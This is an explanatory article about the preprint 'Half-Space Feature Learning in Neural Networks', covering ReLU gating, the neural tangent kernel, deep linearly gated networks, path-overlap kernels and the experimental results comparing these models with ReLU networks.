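# Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks, by Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan and Coauthors

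## Kernel methods, feature learning and the gates of a ReLU network

*Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* is a preprint about what neural networks learn during training, posted in April 2024 by Mahesh Lorik Yadav, Harish Guruprasad Ramaswamy and Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In SGD, a program measures the loss, which is the network's error on some examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The authors argue that the network first learns non-linear features suited to the data, while the loss is still high, and later lowers the loss by combining those features linearly, as a weighted sum.

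No conference version of the paper seems to exist, although its first page carries a 2024 copyright notice of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs a large annual conference. The bibliography site dblp, on its page *Harish G. Ramaswamy*, still listed the work only as a preprint in July 2025. Yadav gave a talk on the ideas in June 2023, before the preprint was posted, and the abstract in IIT Madras' announcement, *Half-space feature learning in neural networks* (2023), is nearly identical to the paper's. The same group's sequel, *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function* by Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), passed peer review and was published at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

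### Units, gates and features

A ReLU network consists of layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum q of its inputs and outputs q if it is positive and zero otherwise. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, write this output as q · G(q), where the gate G(q) is 1 when q is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights are the same for every input, but the gates change with the input, so each input switches on its own part of the network, and only the weights in that part contribute to the output.

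Once the gates are fixed for a given input, the rest of the network is linear. Other theorists also use this simplification. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a study of feature learning in ReLU networks, draws on "gated deep linear networks", in which a gating variable determines which linear pathway each example takes.

A unit in the first hidden layer computes ⟨a, x⟩ − β, where x is the input, a is the list of weights, and ⟨a, x⟩ is their inner product (multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results). An input of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and the points where the unit computes zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The gate is on for points on one side of the hyperplane and off for points on the other. Each side is a half-space. The weights a determine the direction the hyperplane faces, and its position along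 that direction depends on both β and the length of a, as *Some Insights into the Geometry and Training of Neural Networks* (2016) explains.

The word "feature" is looser. In the slides for their ICLR paper, Banerjee and colleagues define it as, typically, a function from inputs to real numbers. An example is the function that returns 1 if a point is in a given half-space and 0 if it isn't. A model learns features if training changes these functions to suit the data, rather than only deciding how much weight to give functions that were fixed in advance.

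Kernel methods belong to the fixed kind. A kernel k(x, x′) is a measure of similarity between two inputs, equal to the inner product of their feature vectors. To predict the label of a new input, a kernel method adds up its similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a coefficient:

f(x) = c₁ k(x, x₁) + … + cₙ k(x, xₙ)

Training finds the coefficients c, while the designer chooses the kernel, and therefore the features, beforehand, and they stay fixed. This makes the mathematics easy, because fitting the coefficients by least squares is a linear algebra problem.

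### The neural tangent kernel

Neural networks look nothing like this at first sight, but Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a kernel inside ordinary gradient descent. Write f(θ, x) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(θ, x), ∇f(θ, x′)⟩

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights, the list of how strongly the output responds to a small change in each one. Two inputs are similar, by this measure, when the same weights matter to both of them in the same way. A training step that raises the output on one will then raise it on the other.

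The formula comes out of the chain rule. Take squared loss and very small steps. Each training example j pushes the weights along its own gradient ∇f(θ, xⱼ), in proportion to its current error. The effect of that push on the output for example i is the inner product of the two gradients, K(xᵢ, xⱼ). If u is the list of outputs on all n training examples, y the list of correct answers and H the n × n table of kernel values, then

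du/dt = −H(t) (u − y)

This holds for any network trained in this way. But H(t) depends on the gradients, which depend on the weights, so in a network of ordinary size the kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that this change vanishes as the layers become infinitely wide. In this limit, the kernel is given by a fixed formula at the random starting point and keeps that value throughout training. With H constant, the equation is the one for kernel regression, and if the outputs start at zero, the trained network's prediction is exactly the kernel method's prediction.

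In this picture, the gradient ∇f(θ, x) serves as the feature vector of x. If the NTK is constant, all the similarities between inputs are the same at the end of training as they were at random initialisation, and the data has influenced only the coefficients. In this sense, there is no feature learning in the kernel regime. The hidden layers still change, however. Jacot and colleagues point out that each hidden unit's activity changes less as width grows, but the changes add up across units, and the lower layers contribute to the fit.

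### Two views and the objections to them

Yadav and his coauthors place their claim between two positions, and they think both are probably wrong.

One position is that real networks, too, are kernel machines to a good approximation. Its best support is a theorem by Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, that a fully trained ReLU network of large but finite width gives predictions within any chosen margin of the NTK's. They also worked out how to compute the kernel exactly for convolutional networks, the standard design for images, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their best kernel, which corresponds to an 11-layer network with global average pooling (averaging over all positions in the image before the final layer), classified 77.43% of the test images correctly, ten percentage points better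 than any earlier pure kernel method on this task. The finite network of the same design reached 82.92%.

Yadav and colleagues object that the theorems need far more units per layer than anyone uses, and that finite networks trained by SGD outperform the kernels on most architectures and datasets. A year later, Banerjee and colleagues write that the constant-NTK setting "simply asserts no feature learning takes place", contrary to the experimental evidence.

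The experimental results are more mixed than that. In the tests by Arora and colleagues without pooling, the kernel beat the network at depths of three, four and six layers, and lost only at eleven and twenty-one, where it scored 64.09% at twenty-one layers against the network's 75.57%. Kernels can also win when there is little data. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) reports that, on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a 14-layer kernel outscored a standard 34-layer network at every size from 10 to 640 images (36.57% to 33.15% at 320), though the network could come out ahead at 1,280. These wins do not make the kernel view adequate as a general account, because a network that was merely an approximate kernel machine should not beat its kernel by five or ten points in any setting. Arora and his coauthors similarly wrote that theory in the NTK regime probably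 cannot fully explain the success of neural networks, and left the gap as an open problem, so their work is a slightly odd citation for the view that Yadav's group uses it to support.

The rival view attributes the success of deep learning to depth. Because each layer builds on the one before, a deep network can represent intricate functions that a shallow one could match only with exponentially many parameters. Theorists have proved this for particular functions. The number of pieces into which a ReLU network can divide its input space may also grow exponentially with depth, and some theorists have proposed that this capacity is why deep learning works.

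The objection here is that gradient descent may not find a function even when the network can represent it. Yadav and colleagues know of no case in which someone built a dataset with a hierarchy and showed that a network discovered it. They also cite a proof that no gradient-based method can learn certain multi-layer structures. Where theorists have proved that networks beat kernels, the function to be learned is essentially of the form u(⟨w, x⟩), which depends on the input x only through its position along a single direction w. A network can gain a good deal by finding w, but a function of this form has no hierarchy.

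This objection is weaker than the one against kernels. It rests on three authors knowing of no examples in 2024, and a proof that some hierarchies are unlearnable doesn't rule out others that can be learned. The group's 2025 paper partly addresses the lack of examples with data labelled by a decision tree, on which ReLU networks succeed and fixed-feature methods fail.

Yadav and his coauthors consider it well established by earlier work that the NTK changes in finite networks, and that it changes in a way that suits the task. They think the mechanism is still unexplained, and they look for it in the gates because of an experiment from four years earlier.

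### The frozen-gate experiment

In 2020 Lakshminarayanan and Amit Vikram Singh, then at IIT Palakkad, studied the gap that Arora's group had left unexplained. In an ordinary ReLU network, the same weights determine which gates are on and what values pass through them. Lakshminarayanan and Singh separated these roles by building two networks of identical shape. The first computes the gates. The second has its own weights and multiplies each of its weighted sums by the gate of the matching unit in the first. They could then freeze the first network and train only the second. Frozen gates still differ from image to image, but the gates for any given image stay the same throughout training.

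The main test used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with four convolutional layers, global average pooling and one further layer of 256 units. With gates taken from an untrained network, accuracy was 67.09%. With gates copied from a trained ReLU network and the other weights trained from new random values, it was 79.68%. The ordinary ReLU network, which learns the gates and the other weights together, reached 80.32%.

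The kernel's 77.43% falls between the scores of networks with random frozen gates and ordinary networks. The frozen-gate networks are also finite, yet they score ten points below the kernel, so finite width alone cannot explain why ordinary networks beat it. Learned gates are the obvious candidate. The 77.43% belongs to the 11-layer kernel of Arora's group, not to the infinite-width version of this particular network. However, the group's pooled kernels of four and six layers scored 75.93% and 76.73%, and using either would leave the order unchanged.

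They also trained a ReLU network for 60 epochs (passes through the training data), copied its gates every ten epochs, and trained fresh weights on each of the six copies. Accuracy rose with each copy, from about 72% for the first to 79.43% for the last. More than half of the gain over random gates came after the tenth epoch. This is slightly at odds with the 2024 claim that features form early, though how much so depends on how high the loss still was at the tenth epoch.

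Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that "almost all useful information is stored in the gates". Their full set of results, with test accuracy in per cent, supports this unevenly:

| Network and training method | Data | Random gates | Copied gates | Ordinary ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD | MNIST | 95.85 | 97.10 | 97.85 |
| Fully connected, Adam | MNIST | 96.02 | 97.82 | 98.14 |
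| Convolutional, no pooling, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 58.92 | 63.06 | 67.02 |
| Convolutional, no pooling, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 64.86 | 71.40 | 72.43 |
| Convolutional, pooling, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 67.36 | 78.52 | 78.90 |
| Convolutional, pooling, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 67.09 | 79.68 | 80.32 |

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and Adam is a common variant of SGD. In the two pooled networks, copied gates close about 95% of the gap between random gates and the full ReLU network. In the unpooled network trained by SGD, they close only half of it. It seems fair to say that most of the useful learning is in the gates, though the proportion depends on the network.

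Lakshminarayanan and Singh ran the reverse experiment in an earlier paper, *Deep Gated Networks* (2020), and the result supports the same conclusion. They held the ordinary weights at their random starting values and trained only the gates. The network reached 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 39% for a deep linear network, which has no gates to learn, and 71% for a standard ReLU network. Training the gates alone evidently improves accuracy considerably, but matching the standard network requires training the weights too.

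There was contrary evidence at the time from Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, who in 2019 had tested the hypothesis that ReLU networks owe their success mainly to the training of the weights. Lakshminarayanan and Singh report that, in those tests, an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer only marginally outperformed one with separate gates. The MNIST rows above show a similar pattern, with about two points between random gates and the full network. Learned gates make a large difference on CIFAR-10, where the images are harder and the networks are deeper.

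None of this explains what the gates learn. The experimenters copied all the gates without working out which inputs each one responds to, and left the question of how training shapes them to future research. One hint comes from an older visualisation study they mention, in which images of the same class tended to switch on similar parts of a network. Finding out more is hard in a ReLU network because only the first layer's gates correspond to half-spaces. A deeper unit receives the outputs of earlier ReLU units, so the boundary at which it switches can bend wherever one of their gates flips. Yadav and colleagues avoided this problem by designing a deep linearly gated network (DLGN), in which a purely linear network computes the gates. Every gate, at any depth, is therefore on in exactly one half-space of the input.

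## Half-space features and the paths of a network

The DLGN comes from viewing an ordinary ReLU network as a sum with one term for each path. A path runs from the input to the output through one unit in each hidden layer, so a network with L hidden layers of m units each has m^L paths. A path is active for an input when all the gates along it are on.

### An ordinary network as a sum over paths

Take a ReLU network without biases. For an input x and a path π, Yadav and colleagues define two quantities. The gating function f_π(x) is the product of the gates along the path, so it is 1 if the path is active and 0 if it isn't. The expert g_π(x) is the product of the weights along the path from its first hidden unit to the output, times ⟨a, x⟩, where a is the list of weights from the input into that first unit. Their first theorem is that the network's output is exactly

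ŷ(x) = Σ_π f_π(x) g_π(x)

The proof consists of multiplying out brackets. A unit in the second layer outputs G · (w₁h₁ + … + wₘhₘ), where G is its gate and h₁, …, hₘ are the outputs of the first layer. Each hⱼ is a gate times a linear function of the input, Gⱼ · ⟨aⱼ, x⟩. Substituting gives one term, G · wⱼ · Gⱼ · ⟨aⱼ, x⟩, for each route to the unit, and every further layer multiplies the number of terms by m.

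Banerjee and colleagues write the same argument with matrices. Let W_ℓ be the weights into layer ℓ, w the output weights, and D_ℓ a matrix with the gates of layer ℓ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

ŷ(x) = wᵀ D_L W_L … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x

A product of matrices is a sum over every way of picking one index at each step, and here each choice of indices is a path. A forward pass computes the same sum with far fewer operations by adding up the terms at each layer before going on to the next. With two inputs and five hidden layers of 16 units, there are 1,048,576 paths, but a forward pass takes only 1,072 multiplications by weights.

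Yadav and colleagues call this a mixture of simple experts. In the classic mixture of experts, a gating model selects which of several neural networks handles an input. Here a single network is the whole mixture, and each expert is only a linear function. But the experts share weights, so training cannot adjust one path alone. In the network with 16 units per layer, each weight between two hidden layers lies on 4,096 paths.

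Lakshminarayanan and Singh had already used this decomposition in 2020. In their version, each path starts at a single input number, so there are d · m^L paths for d inputs. Other theorists use a similar decomposition. For example, *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) pairs a vector computed from the weights along each path with a matrix that records which paths are active.

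### Why the regions of a ReLU path are awkward

The experts are simple, so any complexity in a ReLU network must come from the gating functions. The active path region of π is the set of inputs for which π is active, and in a ReLU network it can have a strange shape.

It can be in several pieces, for a start. Yadav and colleagues give an example with a single input number x, where a path is active between 0.5 and 1.5 and again between 2.5 and 3.5, but not in between. Such a region is easy to build. Write r for the ReLU function, and let a second-layer unit compute

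r(x) − 2r(x − 1) + 2r(x − 2) − 2r(x − 3) − 0.5

This function zigzags and is positive on exactly those two intervals, so the path through the unit r(x) and this unit is active there and nowhere else.

The region where a path is active can also jump when a weight changes slightly. Suppose a second-layer unit computes ε · r(x₁) + r(x₂), and consider the path through r(x₁). If ε is slightly above zero, the path is active on the whole right half of the plane. If ε is slightly below zero, the path is active only in the part of that half where x₂ > |ε|x₁, which is almost exactly the upper right quadrant. Yadav and colleagues give an example with the same jump. The jump makes it hard to track what a path responds to during training, but it barely changes the network's output, because the unit's value in the lost quadrant was only εx₁.

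### The deep linearly gated network

The DLGN replaces these regions with simpler ones. Yadav and colleagues write "we propose" when they introduce it, but it comes from an October 2021 preprint by Lakshminarayanan and Singh, *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality*, which is missing from their reference list. Lakshminarayanan is an author of both papers. In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the same acronym for an unrelated model, the differentiable logic gate network, which is a trainable circuit of two-input Boolean gates.

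A DLGN keeps the two-network layout of the frozen-gate experiment. The gating network, now linear, has weights W:

η₀(x) = x,  η_ℓ(x) = W_ℓ η_{ℓ−1}(x)

The second network, called the value network, has weights U:

h₀(x) = x,  h_ℓ(x) = 1(η_ℓ(x) ≥ 0) ∘ (U_ℓ h_{ℓ−1}(x)),  ŷ(x) = U_{L+1} h_L(x)

Here 1(…) is 1 where the condition holds and 0 where it doesn't, and ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The second theorem in the 2024 paper is that this output is also a sum over paths, with gates that depend only on W and experts that depend only on U.

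A chain of linear maps is linear, so η_ℓ(x) = V_ℓ x, where V_ℓ = W_ℓ … W₂W₁. Each gate in layer ℓ therefore depends on the sign of ⟨v, x⟩ for one row v of V_ℓ. The gate is on in a half-space bounded by its gating hyperplane, ⟨v, x⟩ = 0. A path is active where all L of its gates are on. This region is an intersection of L half-spaces, so it is convex and can't be in several pieces.

The drawback is that the output is no longer continuous. A ReLU unit switches off when its output reaches zero, so the output doesn't jump. In a DLGN, the gate and the value come from different weights, so the value is generally not zero when the gate flips, and the output jumps.

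#### Constant experts

Yadav and colleagues simplify the model further by feeding the value network a list of ones in place of x. Each expert is then a constant, and the output is a weighted sum of functions that are 1 inside a convex region and 0 outside it. They call this the piecewise-constant DLGN and use it in all their illustrations. The input now affects the output only through which side of each gating hyperplane it lies on.

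Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, tested this on networks with separate gates, taking the gates from a trained ReLU network. A four-layer convolutional network scored 79.0% on CIFAR-10 whether the input to the value network was the image or ones. When they also shuffled the layers, so that the gates meant for one layer of the value network went to another, the average over 23 shuffles was 79.3%.

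The path sum helps explain the shuffling result. Every path takes one gate from each layer, and the gates can be multiplied in any order, so the shuffled network has the same collection of path regions. Only the weights that go with each region change. If the value network needed to build complicated features out of simpler ones, layer by layer, shuffling should have hurt its performance.

#### Soft gates for training

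A hard gate does not respond to small changes in its weighted sum, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. ReLU networks can learn anyway because the same weights also determine the values. In a DLGN, the gating weights affect the output only through the gates, and gradient descent would never change them. For training, the group therefore replaces the hard gate with a sigmoid,

σ(βq) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βq))

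which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as q goes from very negative to very positive. A larger β makes the rise steeper. Lakshminarayanan and Singh used β = 10, and Banerjee and colleagues tried values from 3 to 30.

The half-space description is exact only for hard gates. A sigmoid gate with β = 10 and a weighted sum of 0.1 has the value 0.73, so a path through five such gates contributes about a fifth of its full value. The gating hyperplanes are still well defined as the points where the sigmoid equals one half, but the path regions have no sharp boundaries.

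Banerjee and colleagues also describe two variants. DLGN-SF (shallow features) learns the matrices V_ℓ directly rather than as products. DLGN-VT (value tensor) gives every path its own free value, which makes the experts independent but requires m^L numbers. They ran DLGN-VT only with three or four layers of 10 or 20 units.

### A worked example

Take two inputs, two hidden layers and two units per layer, without biases. In the gating network, the first-layer gates are on where x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, and the second-layer gates where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. In the piecewise-constant value network, the two first-layer units start with the values 1 and 2. The first unit of the second layer weights them by 1 and −1, the second unit weights them by 3 and 1, and both output weights are 1. There are four paths:

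| Path (unit in layer 1, unit in layer 2) | Active where | Value | Input (2, −1) | Input (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | active | active |
| 1, 2 | x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 | active | – |
| 2, 1 | x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2 | – | active |
| 2, 2 | x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | – | – |
| Output | | | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

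The forward pass gives the same results. For (2, −1), only the first unit of layer 1 is on, so the layer outputs (1, 0). The second layer turns this into (1, 3), and both of its gates are on, so the sum is 4. For (1, 2), the first layer outputs (1, 2) and the second layer computes (−1, 5). The second layer's second gate is off, which leaves −1.

In a ReLU network with the same gating weights, the last unit receives r(x₁) and r(x₂) instead of x₁ and x₂, so it is on where r(x₁) is greater than r(x₂). The edge of that region follows the diagonal x₁ = x₂ from the upper right to the origin, then bends and runs straight down the vertical axis. In the DLGN, the edge continues along the diagonal to the lower left.

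### Path regions and activation patterns

Most earlier work on the geometry of ReLU networks instead studies activation pattern regions, the sets of inputs for which every unit has the same on/off state. Each input lies in exactly one pattern region but usually in many path regions. For example, an input that turns on 8 of the 16 units in each of five layers has 8⁵ = 32,768 active paths.

Yadav and colleagues argue that path regions are better than pattern regions for studying feature learning, because there are fewer of them (m^L compared with 2^(mL)) and because, in a DLGN, each has at most L faces, while a pattern region can have mL. The point about faces is sound, but the comparison of numbers is misleading because 2^(mL) counts every conceivable pattern, including those that no input produces.

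The worked example has 16 conceivable patterns, but its four gating lines cut the plane into only eight sectors. The authors write that a path region is the union of "precisely" 2^((m−1)L) pattern regions, which would be four here. But three of the path regions contain three sectors each, and the fourth contains one.

The network that Yadav and colleagues trained on points on a circle, with m = 16 and L = 5, has about a million paths and 2⁸⁰ conceivable patterns, roughly 10²⁴. But the 80 gating lines in its DLGN version all pass through the origin, so they cut the circle into at most 160 arcs, and at most 160 patterns occur. That is thousands of times fewer than the number of paths. Patterns can outnumber paths when the input has more dimensions, since 80 hyperplanes through the origin can produce up to about 164,000 patterns in four dimensions and 3.2 million in five. Yadav and colleagues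 may therefore well be right that there are more patterns than paths for images, though by a far smaller margin than their formulas suggest. They themselves cite a proof that a randomly initialised ReLU network has only polynomially many pattern regions.

They cite that proof, and the observation that the number of regions changes little during training, as reasons to doubt that pattern regions are useful. But the regions can move while their total stays the same. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure how densely the boundaries between regions are packed near the data. They add small random shifts to the biases, compute the average amount of boundary in a tiny ball around an input, divide it by the ball's volume, and average this over the data. They call the result local complexity.

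Patel and Montúfar prove bounds that link low local complexity to low-dimensional features in the hidden layers. They also prove that, up to constants and small correction terms, local complexity limits the average steepness of the network's output near the data. They trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images. Late in training, local complexity and steepness both fell, and the network became harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the images. They cite earlier findings that the regions hardly change in the kernel regime but move considerably outside it, which is what one would want from a measure of feature learning. They acknowledge that the link is looser on some other datasets. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites their work among several studies that together establish that training can rearrange ReLU boundaries.

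Pattern regions are useful for some questions about learning. In ReLU networks they also have the advantage of being convex, which path regions need not be. The case for paths is strongest in the DLGN, where each term of the output belongs to one simple region.

### How well the DLGN stands in for a ReLU network

All this is informative about ordinary networks only if the DLGN resembles them. Yadav and colleagues compared accuracy on CIFAR-10, using five convolutional layers with 26 filters each, global average pooling and a further layer of 64 units:

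| Network | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 96.3 | 72.17 |
| DLGN | 85.3 | 73.2 |
| Piecewise-constant DLGN | 84.9 | 72.2 |
| Deep linear network | 42.3 | 40.79 |

The three gated networks are almost equally accurate on new images, although the ReLU network fits its training images much more closely. The authors state that all three also beat "the linear model with empirical NTK features" by a wide margin, but they report no accuracy for that model. The claim would not hold for the best NTKs, since the pooled kernels of Arora's group scored higher than any network in this table.

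The DLGN falls behind with larger networks. The comparisons below use VGG-16, a standard convolutional design, and ResNets, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes.

| Source | Network | CIFAR-10: ReLU | CIFAR-10: DLGN | CIFAR-100: ReLU | CIFAR-100: DLGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | VGG-16 | 93.6 | 87.0 | 73.4 | 61.5 |
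| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 94.0 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 62.5 |
| Yadav and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 91 | 86 | 56.68 | 51.6 |
| Yadav and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 94 | 89 | 73 | 67 |

In the 2024 figures, the gap is about five points on CIFAR-10 and five to six on CIFAR-100. Two years earlier it was six to seven points on CIFAR-10 and ten to twelve on CIFAR-100. The 2021 preprint described results of this kind as recovering more than 83.5% of the standard networks' performance, which is a generous description of a twelve-point loss. It isn't clear why ResNet-110 did better in 2024. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had also tested a version with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of the image, and it reached 89.5% and 66.9%, very close to the later figures. This may be a coincidence, but if the 2024 networks also used max-pooling, their gates would no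 longer be half-spaces, because max-pooling is non-linear.

The DLGN does better on tabular data, such as census or credit records. Banerjee and colleagues compared it with ReLU networks on 20 such datasets, and it scored higher on 18, tied on one and lost on one. Some of this lead may come from tuning, since they list twelve times as many combinations of settings to try for the DLGN as for the ReLU networks.

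On images, the straight boundaries themselves seem to cause much of the loss in accuracy. Lakshminarayanan and Singh found that networks with separate gates came within about three points of standard networks when the gating network had ReLUs, but fell much further behind when it was linear. Bent boundaries evidently help in some way that half-spaces don't, at least in large image networks, and Banerjee and colleagues write that they "currently have no insight" into why.

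## How the features change during training

A network with a million paths has too many features to inspect one by one, so Yadav and colleagues track them through a kernel. The feature vector of an input x is a list with a 1 for each active path and a 0 for each of the others. The inner product of two such lists is the number of paths active for both inputs, which is the overlap kernel:

Λ(x, x′) = Σ_π f_π(x) f_π(x′)

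### Counting shared paths

Computing this number doesn't require listing the paths. A path is active for both inputs if, in every layer, it passes through a unit that is on for both. The choice of unit in one layer doesn't restrict the choice in the next, so the count is a product:

Λ(x, x′) = n₁(x, x′) × n₂(x, x′) × … × n_L(x, x′)

where n_ℓ is the number of units in layer ℓ that are on for both inputs. For the inputs (2, −1) and (1, 2) of the worked example, only the first unit of each layer is on for both, so the overlap is 1 × 1 = 1. Each of these inputs has an overlap of 2 with itself, because each has two active paths.

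Multiplying across layers magnifies small differences. If 12 of the 16 units in each of five layers are on for one input and 8 are on for another, the first input has 248,832 active paths and the second has 32,768. Lakshminarayanan and Singh note that joining the gates of all layers into a single list would give only the sum n₁ + … + n_L. The value network gives a product because its layers are stacked.

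If the gates are fixed and each path has its own free constant value, the network is a linear model on these features, and fitting it is a kernel method with kernel Λ.

### The link to the NTK

In a real value network the paths share weights, so their values aren't free. In their 2020 paper, Lakshminarayanan and Singh proved that the overlap still determines the NTK when the network is wide enough. The gates must be fixed, and each weight of the value network must start at +σ or −σ with equal probability, independently of the gates, where σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. As m grows, the NTK approaches

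K(x, x′) = (L + 1) σ^(2L) ⟨x, x′⟩ Λ(x, x′)

The formula comes from multiplying out the two gradients. The derivative of the output with respect to one weight is a sum over the active paths through that weight, where each term is an input value times the other L weights on the path. The inner product of two gradients is therefore a sum over pairs of paths. If the two paths differ, some weight appears only once in the term, and its random sign makes the term average to zero. If they are the same, each of the L weights appears squared, which gives σ^(2L). Each path contributes L + 1 of these terms, one for each of its weights, and only paths active for both inputs contribute.

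In an ordinary ReLU network, the gates and values start from the same weights, so the independence condition fails. But with frozen random gates, the pooled network was equally accurate on CIFAR-10 whether the two sets of weights were independent or identical.

In the infinite-width limit, fixed gates give a fixed kernel. When the gates change during training, the overlap changes, and so does the NTK. Yadav and colleagues hypothesise that this is how the NTK adapts to the task in ordinary networks. They argue that some such mechanism is needed because each step of gradient descent only follows the current kernel, and nothing in the update rule is designed to improve it.

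But at finite width, the kernel can also change without any change in the gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh show that the NTK jumps whenever a gate flips for some training example, and drifts between flips as the weights along the paths change. The drift would continue even if the gates were frozen. Yadav and colleagues themselves cite work in which the NTK aligns with the data in deep linear networks, which have no gates.

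Some evidence suggests that the gates matter a good deal. When the gates and values have separate trainable weights, the NTK is the sum of a part from each, and Lakshminarayanan and Singh found that the two parts were of similar size on 100 MNIST images. They also trained a ReLU network to tell the digit 4 from the digit 7 and computed yᵀH⁻¹y on 200 images, where y is the list of ±1 labels and H is the matrix of values ⟨x, x′⟩ Λ(x, x′), rescaled to a constant trace. This number is small when the labels lie along directions in which the kernel is strong, which makes them easy to learn. It fell during training, so the overlap Λ came to suit the task better.

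### The order of the layers

Because the overlap is a product, swapping the layers of gates doesn't change it. In a fully connected network with fixed gates, swapping them doesn't change the infinite-width NTK either. Lakshminarayanan and Singh pointed this out in 2021 and checked it with the shuffling test, which trains a separate network for each of the 24 possible orders of four layers.

Shuffling also hardly affected accuracy when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained the gates from scratch together with the values, instead of taking them from a trained network. With the image as input, the four-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.2% in the normal order and averaged 77.3% over the other 23 orders. With a constant input, the figures were 77.7% and 77.8%. The layers in VGG-16 and ResNet-110 differ in width, so the researchers only reversed the order within each block of equally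 wide layers, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

The tests are good evidence against a layer-by-layer hierarchy in the value network, but weaker evidence about the network as a whole. The experimenters shuffled the gates only after the gating network had computed them, and in the runs with published figures the gating network was an ordinary ReLU network with its layers in the usual order. A hierarchy could still have formed in the gating network, an objection the papers don't raise.

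The 2021 tests also included DLGNs, with the same result. A DLGN's gating network is linear, so it can't build non-linear features on top of one another. But DLGNs also fall furthest behind ordinary networks on CIFAR-100, and the lack of a hierarchy is one possible reason.

Depth in the gating network improves accuracy even when the gating network is linear. With VGG-16, a DLGN scored 61.5% on CIFAR-100, against 56.3% for the shallow variant, DLGN-SF. With ResNet-110, the scores were 62.5% and 49.8%. In a fully connected network, both versions can represent the same half-spaces, so part of the gain may come from how gradient descent moves the gates when their weights are multiplied across layers.

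### A circle with a slow half and a fast half

Yadav and colleagues studied how the gates change during training on a problem that is easy to plot. The inputs are points on a circle, and the target is a number that varies slowly along the top half and quickly along the bottom half. They trained a ReLU network, a DLGN and a DLGN with frozen random gates, each with five layers of 16 units, and computed the overlap kernel at the start, after 3 epochs and after 200.

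By epoch 3, the loss had fallen only from 0.5 to 0.25, but both networks with trainable gates already had far more active paths on the slow half than on the fast half. This pattern stayed much the same until the loss was below 0.01. The timing fits the claim that features form early, while the loss is still high.

Both networks converged in about 200 epochs. They fitted the slow half within a few epochs and needed more than 100 for the fast half. The DLGN with frozen gates took over 2,000 epochs, and after 8,000 its output still had rapid wiggles on the slow half, where the target has none.

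The DLGN's gates also show where the extra paths come from. The paper presents four last-layer units as representative, and three of them were on in roughly the top half of the plane. The gating lines all pass through the centre of the circle, so a gate that is on at one point is off at the opposite point. If 12 of the 16 units in each of the five layers are on at the top, only 4 per layer are on at the bottom, and the top has 243 times as many active paths. Some imbalance between opposite points is therefore almost inevitable in this model, but nothing in its design favours the slow side.

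#### Spectral bias

Researchers already knew that networks tend to learn slowly varying functions first, a tendency called spectral bias. It follows from the equation du/dt = −H(u − y) when H is constant. The part of the error along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ then shrinks like e^(−λt), so the parts with larger eigenvalues shrink faster. For the infinite-width NTK on a circle, the eigenvectors are waves around the circle, and those that vary more slowly have larger eigenvalues.

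Yadav and colleagues argue that their result is different because the spectral bias explanation assumes a constant kernel, while their plots show that the NTK changes greatly between the start of training and epoch 200. They could have added that the infinite-width NTK depends only on the angle between two points on the circle, so it is the same in the top and bottom halves. If the kernel is stronger in one half, the cause must be training or, in a narrow network, the random starting weights. Spectral bias could still start this process, since it would influence which errors shrink first and hence which gradients the gates receive.

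#### What the slow convergence proves

Lakshminarayanan and coauthors think the experiment "proves that feature learning does happen" and that efficient learning requires it. The changing kernels support the first claim well, but the second rests on the less convincing comparison with frozen gates.

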